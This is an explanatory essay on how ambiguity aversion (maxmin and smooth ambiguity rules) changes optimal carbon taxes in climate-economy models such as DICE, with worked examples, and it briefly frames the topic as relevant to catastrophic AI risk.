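# Ambiguity Aversion in Climate Policy Models and What It Implies for Catastrophic AI Risk

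## Climate-economy models and the difference between risk and ambiguity

Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of not knowing which probabilities are right. It goes beyond risk aversion, which is a dislike of gambles whose odds are known. Economists first applied ambiguity aversion mainly to finance. Since the 2000s, a small group of them has applied it to climate policy, where governments must decide how deeply to cut greenhouse gas emissions while scientists disagree about how much warming those emissions will cause. They use integrated assessment models, which combine a model of the economy with a simple climate model so that analysts can compare the costs and benefits of cutting emissions (*abatement*).

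The most widely used of these models is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy. The economist William Nordhaus developed the first version around 1990, and most studies of climate ambiguity start from a version of it. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the 2023 version.

### One tonne of carbon dioxide in DICE

DICE models a single world economy that produces one all-purpose good, in five-year time steps. World production in 2020 released about 0.29 tonnes of industrial carbon dioxide per $1,000 of output. Land and ocean have absorbed about 56% of each year's emissions over the past six decades (Allan, Arias et al., *Summary for Policymakers*, 2021). DICE-2023 represents this uptake with four notional reservoirs of atmospheric carbon that drain at different speeds. They drain more slowly as cumulative emissions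 grow, because land and ocean absorb a smaller share of later emissions.

The carbon that stays aloft traps heat. With M for the carbon in the atmosphere and M₁₇₆₅ for its pre-industrial level, the extra heating from carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre, is

F = 3.93 × log₂(M / M₁₇₆₅),

so each doubling of the concentration adds 3.93 watts. Two temperature equations then turn heating into warming. With the parameters in the 2023 working-paper version of *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, a doubling brings about 1.7 °C with a lag of roughly four years and another 1.3 °C with a lag of more than two centuries. The total, 3.0 °C, is the model's *climate sensitivity*: the long-run warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

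Warming reduces output through the *damage function*, the assumed relation between temperature and the share of output lost. In DICE-2023 it is

Ω = 0.003467 × T²,

where T is warming since 1765 in degrees. That gives a loss of 3.1% of world output at 3 °C and 7.0% at 4.5 °C. Because of the square, going from 1.0 to 1.1 °C costs about 0.07% of output while going from 3.0 to 3.1 °C costs about 0.21%, and the harm from one tonne therefore depends on how many other tonnes the world emits. Barrage and Nordhaus built the 3.1% from 1.6 points found in published impact studies, 1.0 point from a study of tipping points, and 0.5 points of their own judgement about what the studies leave out. They calibrated the curve for warming up to 4 °C and caution against using it beyond that. It can be pushed further all the same (it gives 12.5% at 6 °C), and much of the argument about ambiguity turns on what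 happens up there.

Lower output leaves less to consume. DICE converts consumption per person into utility, with each further dollar worth less to richer generations, multiplies by population, discounts the future and adds everything up into one number, welfare. The *social cost of carbon* is the fall in welfare from one more tonne, expressed in dollars of present consumption:

SCC(t) = −(∂W/∂E(t)) / (∂W/∂C(t)),

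with W for welfare, E for emissions and C for consumption.

The cost of abatement, as a share of output, is proportional to the fraction of emissions cut raised to the power 2.6. Cutting all emissions in 2020 would have cost about 11% of output, while cutting half would have cost less than 2%, because the cheapest reductions come first. A solver searches for the path of saving and abatement with the highest welfare. On that path, the last tonne avoided in each period costs as much to avoid as the damage it would have done, so the optimal carbon tax equals the social cost of carbon. In DICE-2023, the world then cuts 39% of emissions by 2050 and 84% by 2100. Warming reaches 2.6 °C in 2100, compared with 3.6 °C under the policies of 2023.

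For emissions in 2020, Barrage and Nordhaus put the social cost of carbon at $66 a tonne under those existing policies and at $50 on the optimal path, where damages are smaller. The figure depends heavily on the discount rate. A dollar lost a century from now counts for about 14 cents today at 2% a year and 2 cents at 4%, so DICE gives $32 a tonne at a constant 5%, $176 at 2% and $485 at 1%. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022) uses a different model and reports a mean of $185 at a near-term rate of 2%, with a 5–95% range of $44 to $413. Tripling the damage coefficient, as some reviews of the impact literature would justify, raises the DICE figure to $124. Compared with these differences, an ambiguity-aversion effect of a few per cent would be negligible, but one that doubled the tax would matter about as much as the choice of damage function.

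The planner has what *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* (2020) calls perfect foresight, and knows both what abatement will cost and what warming will do. Barrage and Nordhaus adjust the discount rate for uncertain economic growth and for the riskiness of climate investments, but they fix climate sensitivity at 3.0 °C.

### Twenty estimates of one number

Scientists have never been able to estimate climate sensitivity that precisely. In its Fifth Assessment Report (2013), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gave a "likely" range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, meaning at least a two-in-three chance that the true value lies within it. The panel also judged values above 6 °C "very unlikely", which can still mean a chance of up to one in ten. The Sixth Assessment Report (2021) narrowed the likely range to 2.5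 to 4 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C. Under the DICE damage function, a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually costs the world 0.8% to 7.0% of its output with the older range and 2.2% to 5.5% with the newer one.

Ranges of this kind summarize individual studies, each with its own full probability distribution. *Ambiguity and climate policy*, by Millner, Dietz and Heal, plots twenty such distributions from papers published between 2001 and 2007. The curves peak at different values and, more importantly for policy, give very different probabilities to extreme warming.

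Heal and Millner (2013), in *Uncertainty and Decision in Climate Change Economics*, explain how twenty competent estimates of the same quantity can differ. A research team usually takes a climate model with many uncertain parameters, runs it in a large number of configurations, and weights the climate sensitivity from each run by how plausible that configuration looks. Some teams weight every run equally, some ask experts for prior beliefs about the parameters, and most of the later ones score runs by how well they reproduce past climate. Four of the papers in the collection give two curves each, based on different priors. Teams also use different evidence, with some drawing on the distant past, some on the cooling after large volcanic eruptions, and some only on the twentieth-century instrumental record.

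Even if researchers pooled the data and agreed on the weights, the models would still differ in how they represent the physics. The IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report (2007) attributed most of the difference in sensitivity between models to clouds, especially low ones. The twenty curves are not independent evidence either, because researchers calibrated the models on related data, and nobody can measure how much one result depends on another. Heal and Millner remark that scientists would need a copy of the Earth to experiment on in order to decide between the models directly.

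Despite the disagreement, nearly all the estimates make a climate sensitivity below 1 °C very unlikely, and most of the curves put most of their weight between 2 and 4.5 °C. The data constrain the estimates least in the upper tails, where damages are worst. The collection also predates the Sixth Assessment, so a newer one would probably show less spread, but there would still be no single best model.

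### Ellsberg's urns

Economists following Frank Knight, who drew the distinction in 1921, use *risk* to mean that the probabilities of the outcomes are known. *Ambiguity*, also called Knightian or deep uncertainty, means that several probability models are plausible and nobody knows which is right. Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) is the standard demonstration that people care about the difference.

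Two urns each hold 100 balls. The first holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion, and the second holds exactly 50 of each. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Most people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but most prefer to bet on the second urn rather than the first, whether the colour is red or black.

No probabilities fit those choices. Preferring red from the second urn implies that red has a probability below one half in the first, and preferring black from the second implies the same about black. But every ball in the first urn is red or black, so the two probabilities must add up to one.

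Ellsberg's better-known version uses only one urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. People tend to bet on red rather than black, but on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". The second choice is the same as the first, except that yellow also wins the prize in both bets. Under the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms on which the statistician Leonard Savage had founded expected utility theory, adding the same prize to both bets should not change which one people choose.

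Ellsberg's evidence was thin. He reported answers to hypothetical questions, gathered in what he described as nonexperimental conditions, and a minority of his respondents preferred the unknown urn. The result was forceful because many respondents, including Savage himself, declined to change their minds when shown that their choices conflicted with the axioms. Millner and colleagues point to later experiments with the same outcome. But the economists Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu kept to the axioms, and Howard Raiffa thought people needed more practice in obeying them. Whether ambiguity aversion is a reasonable standard for public policy or a stubborn mistake is still in dispute, and people's choices between urns cannot settle the question.

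Climate sensitivity fits Ellsberg's description of ambiguity well. He argued that ambiguity can be high even when information is plentiful, if the information's reliability or relevance is doubtful, and particularly when opinion and evidence conflict.

### What expected utility does with disagreement

Expected utility theory tells a decision-maker to multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability, add up the products, and pick the policy with the highest total. It can accommodate rival models. Suppose model *m* implies an expected utility EU_m(a) for a level of abatement *a*, and the decision-maker gives that model a weight p_m, a *second-order probability* of its being the right one. The value of the policy is then

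V(a) = Σ p_m EU_m(a).

Since expected utility is linear in probabilities, this sum equals the expected utility under a single distribution, the weighted average of all the models' distributions. Disagreement among the models therefore affects the decision only through this average.

Suppose, for example, that climate sensitivity is either 3 °C or 6 °C and that carbon dioxide doubles, so the long-run loss under the DICE damage function is either 3.1% or 12.5% of output. In the first case, all experts agree that the chance of the high value is 10%. In the second, half of them put it at 2% and half at 18%, and the decision-maker trusts both groups equally. The expected loss is about 4.1% in the first case. In the second, the two groups' estimates imply expected losses of 3.3% and 4.8%, which also average to 4.1%. Expected utility is also the same in both cases, whatever the degree of risk aversion,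 and so is the optimal carbon tax.

Expected utility does account for uncertainty. In the example, a planner who put the average sensitivity of 3.3 °C into the damage function would get a loss of 3.8%, whereas averaging the losses from the two possibilities gives 4.1%. Risk aversion widens the gap further. Disagreement can matter in the same way, because combining several distinct distributions often produces a wide one, but a known risk of the same width would matter just as much. The contribution of ambiguity aversion is only the effect beyond this, so a study that compares an ambiguity-averse planner with the deterministic version of DICE will exaggerate it.

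A committed Bayesian thinks the blended distribution leaves nothing out, because the weights already contain everything the decision-maker believes about the models. Millner and colleagues answer that nobody can objectively derive such weights for the twenty sensitivity curves, or single out a best study, and that the spread is itself information about how little is known. The first point is awkward for them because their own decision rule also needs a weight for every curve, though it differs in how it then uses the spread. Ellsberg has a stronger reply, which is that a person can weigh all the evidence, arrive at a probability, and still ask how far to rely on it. The blended distribution doesn't include that judgement. In the two-urn case, the blend is fifty-fifty for both urns, yet most people still prefer one of them.

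People concerned with catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence look to this literature because it offers a quantitative example of using ambiguity to justify precaution. Climate economists have expressed the argument in equations and used calibrated models to calculate a carbon tax in dollars per tonne. Nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for AI with the same confidence.

Climate-economy models have been used to study how much precaution ambiguity aversion adds to what ordinary risk already justifies, and under what conditions. The published answers range from almost nothing to very large.

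## How ambiguity-averse rules weigh competing models

Under expected utility, disagreement between models affects a decision only through the average forecast. Economists have proposed several rules under which the disagreement itself also affects the decision, and two are common in the climate literature. Maxmin expected utility evaluates each policy using the model least favourable to it. The smooth ambiguity model averages over all the models but penalises policies whose expected results differ between them.

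### Maxmin expected utility

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option with the best worst case in the 1940s. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave the idea its modern form. The value of a policy *a* is

V(a) = min over P in C of E_P[u(a)],

where u is the utility of the outcome, C is the set of probability distributions that the decision-maker takes seriously, and E_P is the expectation when P is the right one. With a finite list of models, V(a) is simply the lowest of the expected utilities EU_m(a).

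The rule reproduces Ellsberg's two-urn choices. Suppose winning has a utility of 1 and losing a utility of 0, and the player thinks that between 40 and 60 of the unknown urn's 100 balls are red. A bet on red from that urn is then worth 0.4, and so is a bet on black, because the worst case is 40 red balls for the first bet and 60 for the second. Either bet on the known urn is worth 0.5, so the player prefers the known urn.

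Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the formula from axioms about choice. Standard expected utility requires that mixing two options with the same third option never changes which of them a person prefers. They kept this requirement only for third options that pay the same in every state of the world, since an uncertain third option may offset the uncertainty in one of the first two. They then added an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a person who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. This is plausible in the case of the unknown urn, because someone who tosses a fair coin to choose between betting on red and betting on black wins with a probability of one half, whatever the urn contains.

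The maxmin rule has two drawbacks for policy work. First, the set C reflects both what a planner knows and how averse the planner is to ambiguity. A planner with a larger set may have worse information, or may be more cautious about the same information, and an economist can't tell which from the planner's choices. Second, the rule ignores how plausible each model is. If someone adds a twenty-first curve to the twenty estimates of climate sensitivity, and it implies a lower expected utility than all the others under every policy, the original twenty no longer affect the decision.

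### The smooth ambiguity model

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, separated beliefs from attitudes. With a finite list of models, their rule is

V(a) = Σ p_m φ(EU_m(a)).

As before, EU_m(a) is model m's expected utility and p_m is its second-order probability. The function φ is increasing. The models and p_m represent the decision-maker's information, while the curvature of u represents attitudes to risk and the curvature of φ attitudes to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the formula reduces to expected utility. If φ is concave, so that it flattens as expected utility rises, the decision-maker dislikes a spread in expected utilities across models, just as a risk-averse person dislikes a spread in income.

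The function φ combines two utility functions: u, for prizes in lotteries with known odds, and v, for prizes in bets on which model is right. Klibanoff and colleagues assume that people maximise expected utility within each kind of gamble, and show that φ is then v applied to the inverse of u. This function is concave when people are more averse to risk in bets on models than in lotteries. Klibanoff and colleagues describe someone who puts the chance that a certain expert is the best informed at 20%, regards that guess as much less reliable than a 20% chance in a lottery, and wants to be more careful with it.

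A bet on which climate model is right may never be settled, because nobody may ever find out. The authors concede this and suggest using verifiable events instead, such as one expert proving better informed than another. The economist Larry Epstein argued in 2010 that Ellsberg-style thought experiments create a paradox for the smooth ambiguity model. Klibanoff and colleagues replied in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (2012) that the model handles these experiments naturally, and in some respects better than maxmin does.

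They measure ambiguity aversion by the coefficient −φ″/φ′, on the pattern of the usual measure of risk aversion. It is constant only for the exponential form,

φ(x) = −(1/α) e^(−αx),

where α is the coefficient. With this form, adding the same amount of utility to every outcome never changes a choice. The coefficient has no meaning apart from the utility scale, however: if an economist doubles all the utilities, α has to be halved to describe the same person.

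### Adjusted model weights

The best level of abatement is the one at which a little more of it no longer raises V. Setting the derivative of the smooth formula to zero gives

Σ p_m φ′(EU_m(a)) × dEU_m/da = 0.

Dividing by the sum of all the terms p_n φ′(EU_n(a)) leaves the solution unchanged and turns the multipliers into weights that add up to one:

p̂_m = p_m φ′(EU_m(a)) / Σ p_n φ′(EU_n(a)).

These are the *adjusted model weights*. Millner and colleagues point out that the condition for the best policy is the same as under expected utility, with p̂_m in place of p_m. An ambiguity-averse planner therefore acts at the margin like an expected-utility planner with more pessimistic beliefs. Because φ′ is largest where expected utility is low, models that predict bad outcomes gain weight and the others lose it. More aversion always shifts the weights further in that direction.

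The adjusted weights depend on the policy, so they differ from beliefs that were pessimistic from the start. A policy that brings the models' expected utilities closer together also brings the adjusted weights closer to the original ones. Heavier weight on the pessimistic models leads the planner to abate more only if abatement does more good in those models than in the others.

With the exponential form, each adjusted weight is proportional to p_m e^(−α EU_m), and the relative weight of any two models is

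p̂₁ / p̂₂ = (p₁ / p₂) × e^(α (EU₂ − EU₁)).

As α falls to zero, the last factor goes to one and the original weights return, which is expected utility. As α grows without limit, the factor grows without limit whenever model 1 has the lower expected utility. All the weight moves to the worst model, and the planner follows maxmin. The original weights drop out, provided that the worst model had some positive weight, however small. (The exponential form also ties the smooth model to multiplier preferences, in which an imagined opponent distorts the probabilities at a cost.)

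### Two models of one catastrophe

To illustrate the size of the adjustment, suppose consumption is 1 normally and 0.8 after a catastrophe. Utility is the natural logarithm of consumption, so it is 0 without the catastrophe and ln 0.8 ≈ −0.223 with it. An optimistic model puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, and a pessimistic one puts it at 19%. The planner weights the two models equally, and φ is exponential with a coefficient of 10.

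The expected utilities are

- optimistic model: 0.01 × (−0.223) = −0.0022
- pessimistic model: 0.19 × (−0.223) = −0.0424

The slope of φ is e^(−10x), which gives 1.023 at the first value and 1.528 at the second. The adjusted weight of the pessimistic model is therefore

1.528 / (1.528 + 1.023) ≈ 0.60,

and the effective probability of catastrophe is 0.60 × 19% + 0.40 × 1% ≈ 11.8%, compared with 10% under expected utility.

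A measure that slightly reduces the damage from the catastrophe has an expected benefit proportional to the probability of catastrophe, so the ambiguity-averse planner values it about 18% more than an expected-utility planner would. If both models had put that probability at 10%, the two planners would have valued the measure equally.

| Coefficient α | Weight of pessimistic model | Effective probability | Consumption the planner would give up to rule out the catastrophe |
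|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (expected utility) | 0.50 | 10.0% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 0.51 | 10.2% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 0.60 | 11.8% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 18.7% | 3.5% |
| Infinite (maxmin) | 1.00 | 19.0% | 4.2% |

The last column rises more slowly than the effective probability at first. At a coefficient of 10, the planner would pay only about 9% more to eliminate the catastrophe, because eliminating it also removes the disagreement that shifted the weights.

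Although one model puts the chance of catastrophe nineteen times higher than the other, the adjustment is modest because the coefficient multiplies the difference between their expected utilities, which is only 0.04. A larger loss would widen that difference and shift more weight. The same table could support the claim that ambiguity hardly matters or the claim that it nearly doubles the effective risk, depending on which coefficient is realistic.

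The effective probability cannot exceed 19%, however large the coefficient of ambiguity aversion. Ambiguity aversion only redistributes weight among the listed models, so its largest possible effect depends on how bad the worst model is.

### Decisions over time

Governments can set a carbon tax, watch the temperature for some years and then set the tax again. An obvious way to extend ambiguity-averse rules to such repeated decisions is to apply them to the whole future at once, revise the weights on the models by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives, and then apply the rules again to the remaining decisions. Under this approach, a government may later reject the tax its original plan specified for the evidence it has since observed.

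An ambiguity-averse player can make a plan and then abandon it after learning something new. Take Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it is, the player wins. If not, the player bets on red or black. Before the announcement, planning to bet on black wins with exactly 60 of the 90 balls, while planning to bet on red wins with between 30 and 90, so an ambiguity-averse player plans to bet on black. If the ball is not yellow, the chance of red is between one third and one, and the chance of black is between zero and two thirds, so a maxmin player switches to red. An exponential smooth player who initially gave equal weight to "no black balls" and "no yellow balls" also switches.

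Black was attractive only in combination with yellow, because any shortage of one meant more of the other. Ruling out yellow removes that protection. In the smooth formula, the decision maker first evaluates φ′ at the expected utility of the entire plan, including possibilities that the evidence later rules out. After seeing the evidence, the decision maker evaluates φ′ at the expected utility of the remaining possibilities only. The adjusted weights therefore change for a reason unrelated to which model the evidence favours. Expected utility avoids this problem because its φ′ is constant.

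Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2009), in *Recursive smooth ambiguity preferences*, solved it by building the value of the future up one period at a time. In a simple form,

V_t = u(c_t) + β φ⁻¹( Σ p_m,t φ( E_m[V_t+1] ) ).

V_t is the value of the current situation at time *t*, c_t is consumption, β is the discount factor, p_m,t is the current weight of model *m*, and E_m is the expectation under that model. The inverse function φ⁻¹ converts the result back into units of utility so it can be added to today's utility. Economists solve the equation backwards from the distant future. Today's value already reflects the choices the planner will want to make tomorrow, so tomorrow's planner has no reason to depart from the plan. The urn player would foresee choosing red and would have to give up the known two-in-three chance.

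Differentiating this equation gives the same adjusted weights, multiplied by a common factor. *Pricing an Unknown Climate* (Jensen and Traeger, 2022) applies the recursive model to carbon taxes and calls the weights pessimism and the common factor *ambiguity prudence*. The factor matters when costs come today and benefits come in an ambiguous future. It equals one for exponential φ and exceeds one if ambiguity aversion declines as people become better off.

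Maxmin can be made consistent too, but this can require including probabilities known to be wrong. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, showed that consistency leads to "rectangular" sets of probabilities, which contain every combination of beliefs about the next step with beliefs about the steps after it. For the urn, such a set would combine a one-third chance of "not yellow" with a one-third chance of red given "not yellow". This combination gives red a probability of one ninth, although everyone knows that it is one third.

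The recursive smooth model also makes strong assumptions about learning. The planner revises the weights by Bayes' rule and anticipates doing so, which requires knowing how likely each model makes future observations. In Jensen and Traeger's version, the planner knows the odds of random temperature shocks but not the climate sensitivity, and each new temperature reading narrows the range of plausible sensitivities. The true value is among those considered from the start, so this approach leaves out *misspecification*, the possibility that every model under consideration is wrong. Millner and colleagues calculate two extreme cases instead of modelling gradual learning, one in which all ambiguity disappears after a single period and one in which none ever does.

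Two models that forecast the same temperature for next year but different climates for 2150 give the same expectation for V_t+1, because next year's planner will have seen the same evidence whichever model is right. The difference between them therefore adds nothing to this year's penalty and counts only in the periods when their forecasts diverge. A planner who instead applies φ once to the whole future penalises all the differences immediately, and this alone can make the measured effect larger.

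### Giving weight to the climate sceptics' model

The rules' behavior is instructive when one of the models is wildly optimistic. In *The Agnostic's Response to Climate Deniers*, a working paper later published in the *European Economic Review*, van der Ploeg and Rezai (2017) model a planner who is unsure whether human emissions warm the planet at all. One of the planner's models is the 2013 version of DICE. The other has the same economy and damages, but industrial emissions never enter the atmosphere, and warming peaks at 1.3 °C whatever anyone does.

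Under expected utility, as the weight on the sceptics' model increases, the carbon tax falls almost in proportion, while peak warming rises slowly at first and then quickly. The warming figures below assume the scientists are right.

| Weight on sceptics' model | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax in 2020, $ per tonne of CO₂ | 21.1 | 19.1 | 15.0 | 10.8 | 6.6 | 2.2 | 0 |
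| Peak warming, °C | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |

In the version van der Ploeg and Rezai published in 2019, the tax also falls from $21 to $19 at a weight of 10%.

Ambiguity aversion reduces the weight on the sceptics' model because welfare is higher under that model. With an ambiguity aversion coefficient of 800, a 50% weight shrinks to an adjusted weight of about 20%, which raises the tax from $10.8 to $17.1 and lowers peak warming from 4.2 to 3.6 °C. A 90% weight needs a coefficient of 2,000 to shrink as far. Without ambiguity aversion, peak warming rises by more than half a degree once the weight on the sceptics exceeds about a third, but with a coefficient of 800 that threshold is 70%.

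These coefficients are much larger than the 10 in the two-model example because van der Ploeg and Rezai use a different measure, *relative* ambiguity aversion. Their rule raises the ratio of the two models' welfare levels to the power of the coefficient, then multiplies the odds on the scientists' model by the result. Total welfare is worth roughly 105 times a year's world output in both models, and the models differ by only about 0.16% of that total. A coefficient of 800 turns this difference into a factor of nearly four, while a coefficient of 60 gives a factor of only 1.1. In their slides *Climate Economics for the Age of President Trump* (2017), Rezai and van der Ploeg describe 60 as a typical macroeconomic estimate. At that value and a weight of 61% on the sceptics, peak warming falls only from 4.5 to 4.3 °C.

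Even infinite ambiguity aversion only brings the tax back to $21.1 a tonne, the level the planner would have chosen without considering the sceptics. At a 10% weight, ambiguity aversion can therefore add at most $2 a tonne. The study shows that ambiguity aversion can protect a policy against an optimistic model. It provides little evidence about how far the aversion could push policy beyond the mainstream, because the planner's list contains no model more pessimistic than DICE.

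Van der Ploeg and Rezai also reduce the problem to a yes-or-no choice, with welfare measured as a percentage of one year's world output relative to the case in which the scientists are right and nobody prices carbon:

| | Price carbon | Do not price carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists right | 17 | 0 |
| Sceptics right | 34 | 41 |

An expected-utility planner prices carbon unless the sceptics have at least a 70% chance of being right. Under maxmin, the planner compares the worst outcomes, 17 with a carbon price and 0 without, and prices carbon regardless of the chances. Savage's *minimax regret* rule picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much better the planner could have done with hindsight. The regret is 7 for pricing carbon needlessly and 17 for failing to price it when the scientists are right, so this rule also favours pricing carbon. If damages climb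 steeply enough to destroy half of output at 6 °C, the two regrets become 12 and 189.

Maxmin and minimax regret part ways when there are more models to choose from. Rezai and van der Ploeg (2017), in *Climate Policies under Climate Model Uncertainty*, attach the climate components of DICE and two other integrated assessment models, FUND and PAGE, to a single model of the economy, and add a version in which emissions do no harm. They work out the best policy for each of the four and test it in the other three. The initial carbon taxes are $76 a tonne of carbon for DICE, $51 for FUND, $47 for PAGE and zero for the sceptics' version. (A tonne of carbon makes about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide.)

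Maxmin selects the DICE policy because warming in this set-up is most severe with the DICE climate. Minimax regret selects the FUND policy if the planner leaves out the sceptics' version and the PAGE policy if the planner includes it. Adding this optimistic model therefore lowers the tax under minimax regret from $51 to $47 but does not change the maxmin policy. Neither rule lets the planner specify how unlikely the model is.

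## When ambiguity aversion raises abatement and when it lowers it

An ambiguity-averse planner gives extra weight to models that predict low welfare. The effect on abatement depends on whether those models predict low welfare because of bad climate outcomes, expensive emissions cuts, or cuts that don't work. If the model with the lowest predicted welfare assumes that abatement is extremely expensive, and that is why its prediction is so low, giving it extra weight is a reason to abate less.

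The planner favours policies that narrow the spread of expected utilities across the models. Abatement usually does this when the models disagree about how bad unchecked warming would be, because their damage estimates differ less when emissions are low. It widens the spread when they disagree about how much abatement costs.

### The condition on the models

Let a₀ be the best level of abatement under expected utility, so that the average marginal benefit across the models, Σ p_m EU′_m(a₀), is zero. In the smooth ambiguity model, the effect of slightly more abatement at that point is

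dV/da = Cov( φ′(EU_m), EU′_m ),

where the covariance is taken across models with the original weights p_m. The covariance is positive if abatement helps most in the models with low expected utility, where φ′ is largest. An ambiguity-averse planner then goes beyond a₀. The variance of expected utility across the models changes at the rate 2 Cov(EU_m, EU′_m), which is negative in the same situation, so the extra abatement also narrows the spread.

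Millner and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general result. They assume that abatement has diminishing returns in every model. Suppose that, at every level of abatement, the lower a model's expected utility is, the more good a little extra abatement does in that model. Any increase in ambiguity aversion then raises the best level of abatement. If abatement instead does the least good in the models with low expected utility, greater ambiguity aversion lowers it. (They call the two patterns *anti-comonotonic* and *comonotonic*.)

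The condition is demanding because the models must keep the same ranking at every level of abatement, and their expected-utility curves can never cross. Millner, Dietz and Heal point out in the published version, *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy* (2012), that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and that only evidence can show whether it holds. With twenty sensitivity curves and several uncertain economic parameters, the condition could easily fail somewhere without changing the direction of the overall effect.

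### Disagreement about the climate and about costs

Their main example has two models. In one, the climate does not respond to human emissions. In the other it does, and damages may be high or low, with abatement raising the probability π(a) that they are low. If Λ(a) is the utility cost of abatement, u₀ the utility of today's climate, and d_H and d_L the losses in the two damage states, the expected utilities are

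- insensitive climate: u₀ − Λ(a)
- sensitive climate: u₀ − Λ(a) − d_H + π(a)(d_H − d_L)

The sensitive-climate model always has the lower expected utility, and abatement helps only in that model. Abatement costs the same in both models, so its cost doesn't affect the gap between their expected utilities, which shrinks as π(a) rises. Greater ambiguity aversion therefore always raises abatement here.

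Suppose high damages reduce utility by 10 units and low damages reduce it by 2. Cutting a fraction *a* of emissions reduces utility by 4a² and makes the probability of low damages 1 − (1 − a)². With equal weights on the two models, an expected-utility planner cuts emissions by 50%. A planner with exponential φ and a coefficient of 0.25 cuts them by 58%, and a maxmin planner cuts them by 67%.

Now suppose everyone agrees that the benefits of abatement equal the average of the two models above, but its cost could be either 2a² or 6a². An expected-utility planner still cuts 50%. Because abatement now widens the gap between the models, the ambiguity-averse planner cuts 49%, and a maxmin planner cuts 40%. The coefficient of 0.25 has little effect here because the two cost models differ by only 1 unit of utility at a 50% cut, whereas the climate models differ by 4.

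Real climate policy involves both kinds of ambiguity. Millner and colleagues argue that disagreement about the science and economic impacts matters most when abatement is low, and disagreement about technology matters most when it is high. They expect disagreement about the science and impacts to dominate over a reasonable range of policies. At the very high end of the estimates available to them, holding carbon dioxide at 450 parts per million would cost about 10% of world output in present value, which they compare to one year of a recession twice as deep as the one the United States had just had. They contrast this with the lasting global catastrophe they would expect if climate sensitivity were above about 6 °C.

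In a column for the economics site VoxEU, they acknowledge that their simple account assumes no uncertainty about the cost of cutting emissions. They defend this as a reasonable shortcut because that uncertainty is thought to be much smaller. Their formal results depend on this judgement about relative sizes.

It is harder to assume that ambiguity aversion raises abatement when private investors have to pay for it. *Ambiguity vs. Risk in Investment Decisions*, which uses green finance as an example, shows that under quite general conditions ambiguity deters investment more than an equivalent risk does. An investor who finances a new low-carbon technology bears the ambiguity about its returns, while most of the benefit of a less ambiguous climate goes to other people. Ambiguity aversion could therefore lead a government to want more abatement and private investors to supply less of it.

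### Abatement as insurance

The working paper by Millner and colleagues contains another example, absent from the published article, of how ambiguity aversion affects a policy that costs more than it saves on average.

Let *a* be the fraction of climate damage that abatement removes. Under each model, damage follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The models disagree about its mean, and those means are themselves normally distributed around D with standard deviation σ₀. Removing all the damage would cost k, and partial removal costs proportionately less. Utility is exponential with risk aversion A, and φ(U) = −(−U)^(1+ξ)/(1+ξ), where ξ measures ambiguity aversion. With c₀ for consumption before damage and abatement, the planner's problem then reduces to maximising

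c₀ − (1 − a)D − ka − (A/2)(1 − a)² (σ² + (1 + ξ)σ₀²).

The first three terms are average consumption and the last is a penalty for uncertainty. Ambiguity aversion multiplies the variance between models, σ₀², but leaves the variance within each model alone. Setting the derivative to zero gives

a* = 1 − (k − D) / [A(σ² + (1 + ξ)σ₀²)].

Millner and colleagues make an algebraic slip, writing a plus sign where this formula has a minus. They therefore conclude that ambiguity aversion raises abatement if abatement's expected benefit exceeds its cost, and lowers it otherwise. Correcting the sign reverses this conclusion.

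If abatement costs more than it saves on average (k greater than D), the planner removes only part of the damage, and greater ambiguity aversion raises that part towards 100%. If abatement saves more than it costs on average, the formula gives a value above 100%, because the model lets the planner turn damage into profit and gamble on it, and ambiguity aversion reduces that gamble. If abatement is capped at 100%, the planner in this case removes all the damage, whatever the degree of ambiguity aversion.

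Suppose average damage is 4 units of consumption, removing all of it costs 5, both standard deviations are 2 and A is 0.25. An expected-utility planner removes half the damage, and a planner with ξ = 2 removes three quarters. Both pay more than they expect to save, as households do when they insure against fire. So ambiguity aversion can justify some abatement whose average cost exceeds its average benefit, provided that the ambiguity is about the damage and abatement reliably reduces that damage.

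### Expert disagreement about a catastrophe

Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni, in *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, restate the problem in terms of the probability of a catastrophe. Experts can estimate this probability, whereas the variance of expected utilities is too abstract to read off a survey of scientists.

Their model has two periods. In the first, the planner has income w₁ and pays a known cost c(a) for abatement. In the second, income is w₂, or w₂ − L if a catastrophe occurs. Expert θ puts the probability of catastrophe at p(a, θ), which falls as abatement rises, and the planner gives that expert a weight q_θ. Expected utility in the second period, according to that expert, is

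EU_θ(a) = v(w₂) − p(a, θ) [v(w₂) − v(w₂ − L)],

and the planner maximises

v(w₁ − c(a)) + β φ⁻¹( Σ q_θ φ(EU_θ(a)) ).

All the experts agree on the term in square brackets, so they differ about welfare only because they differ about the probability. Berger and colleagues define *model disagreement* as the variance of that probability across experts at a given level of abatement:

σ²(a) = Var_θ[ p(a, θ) ].

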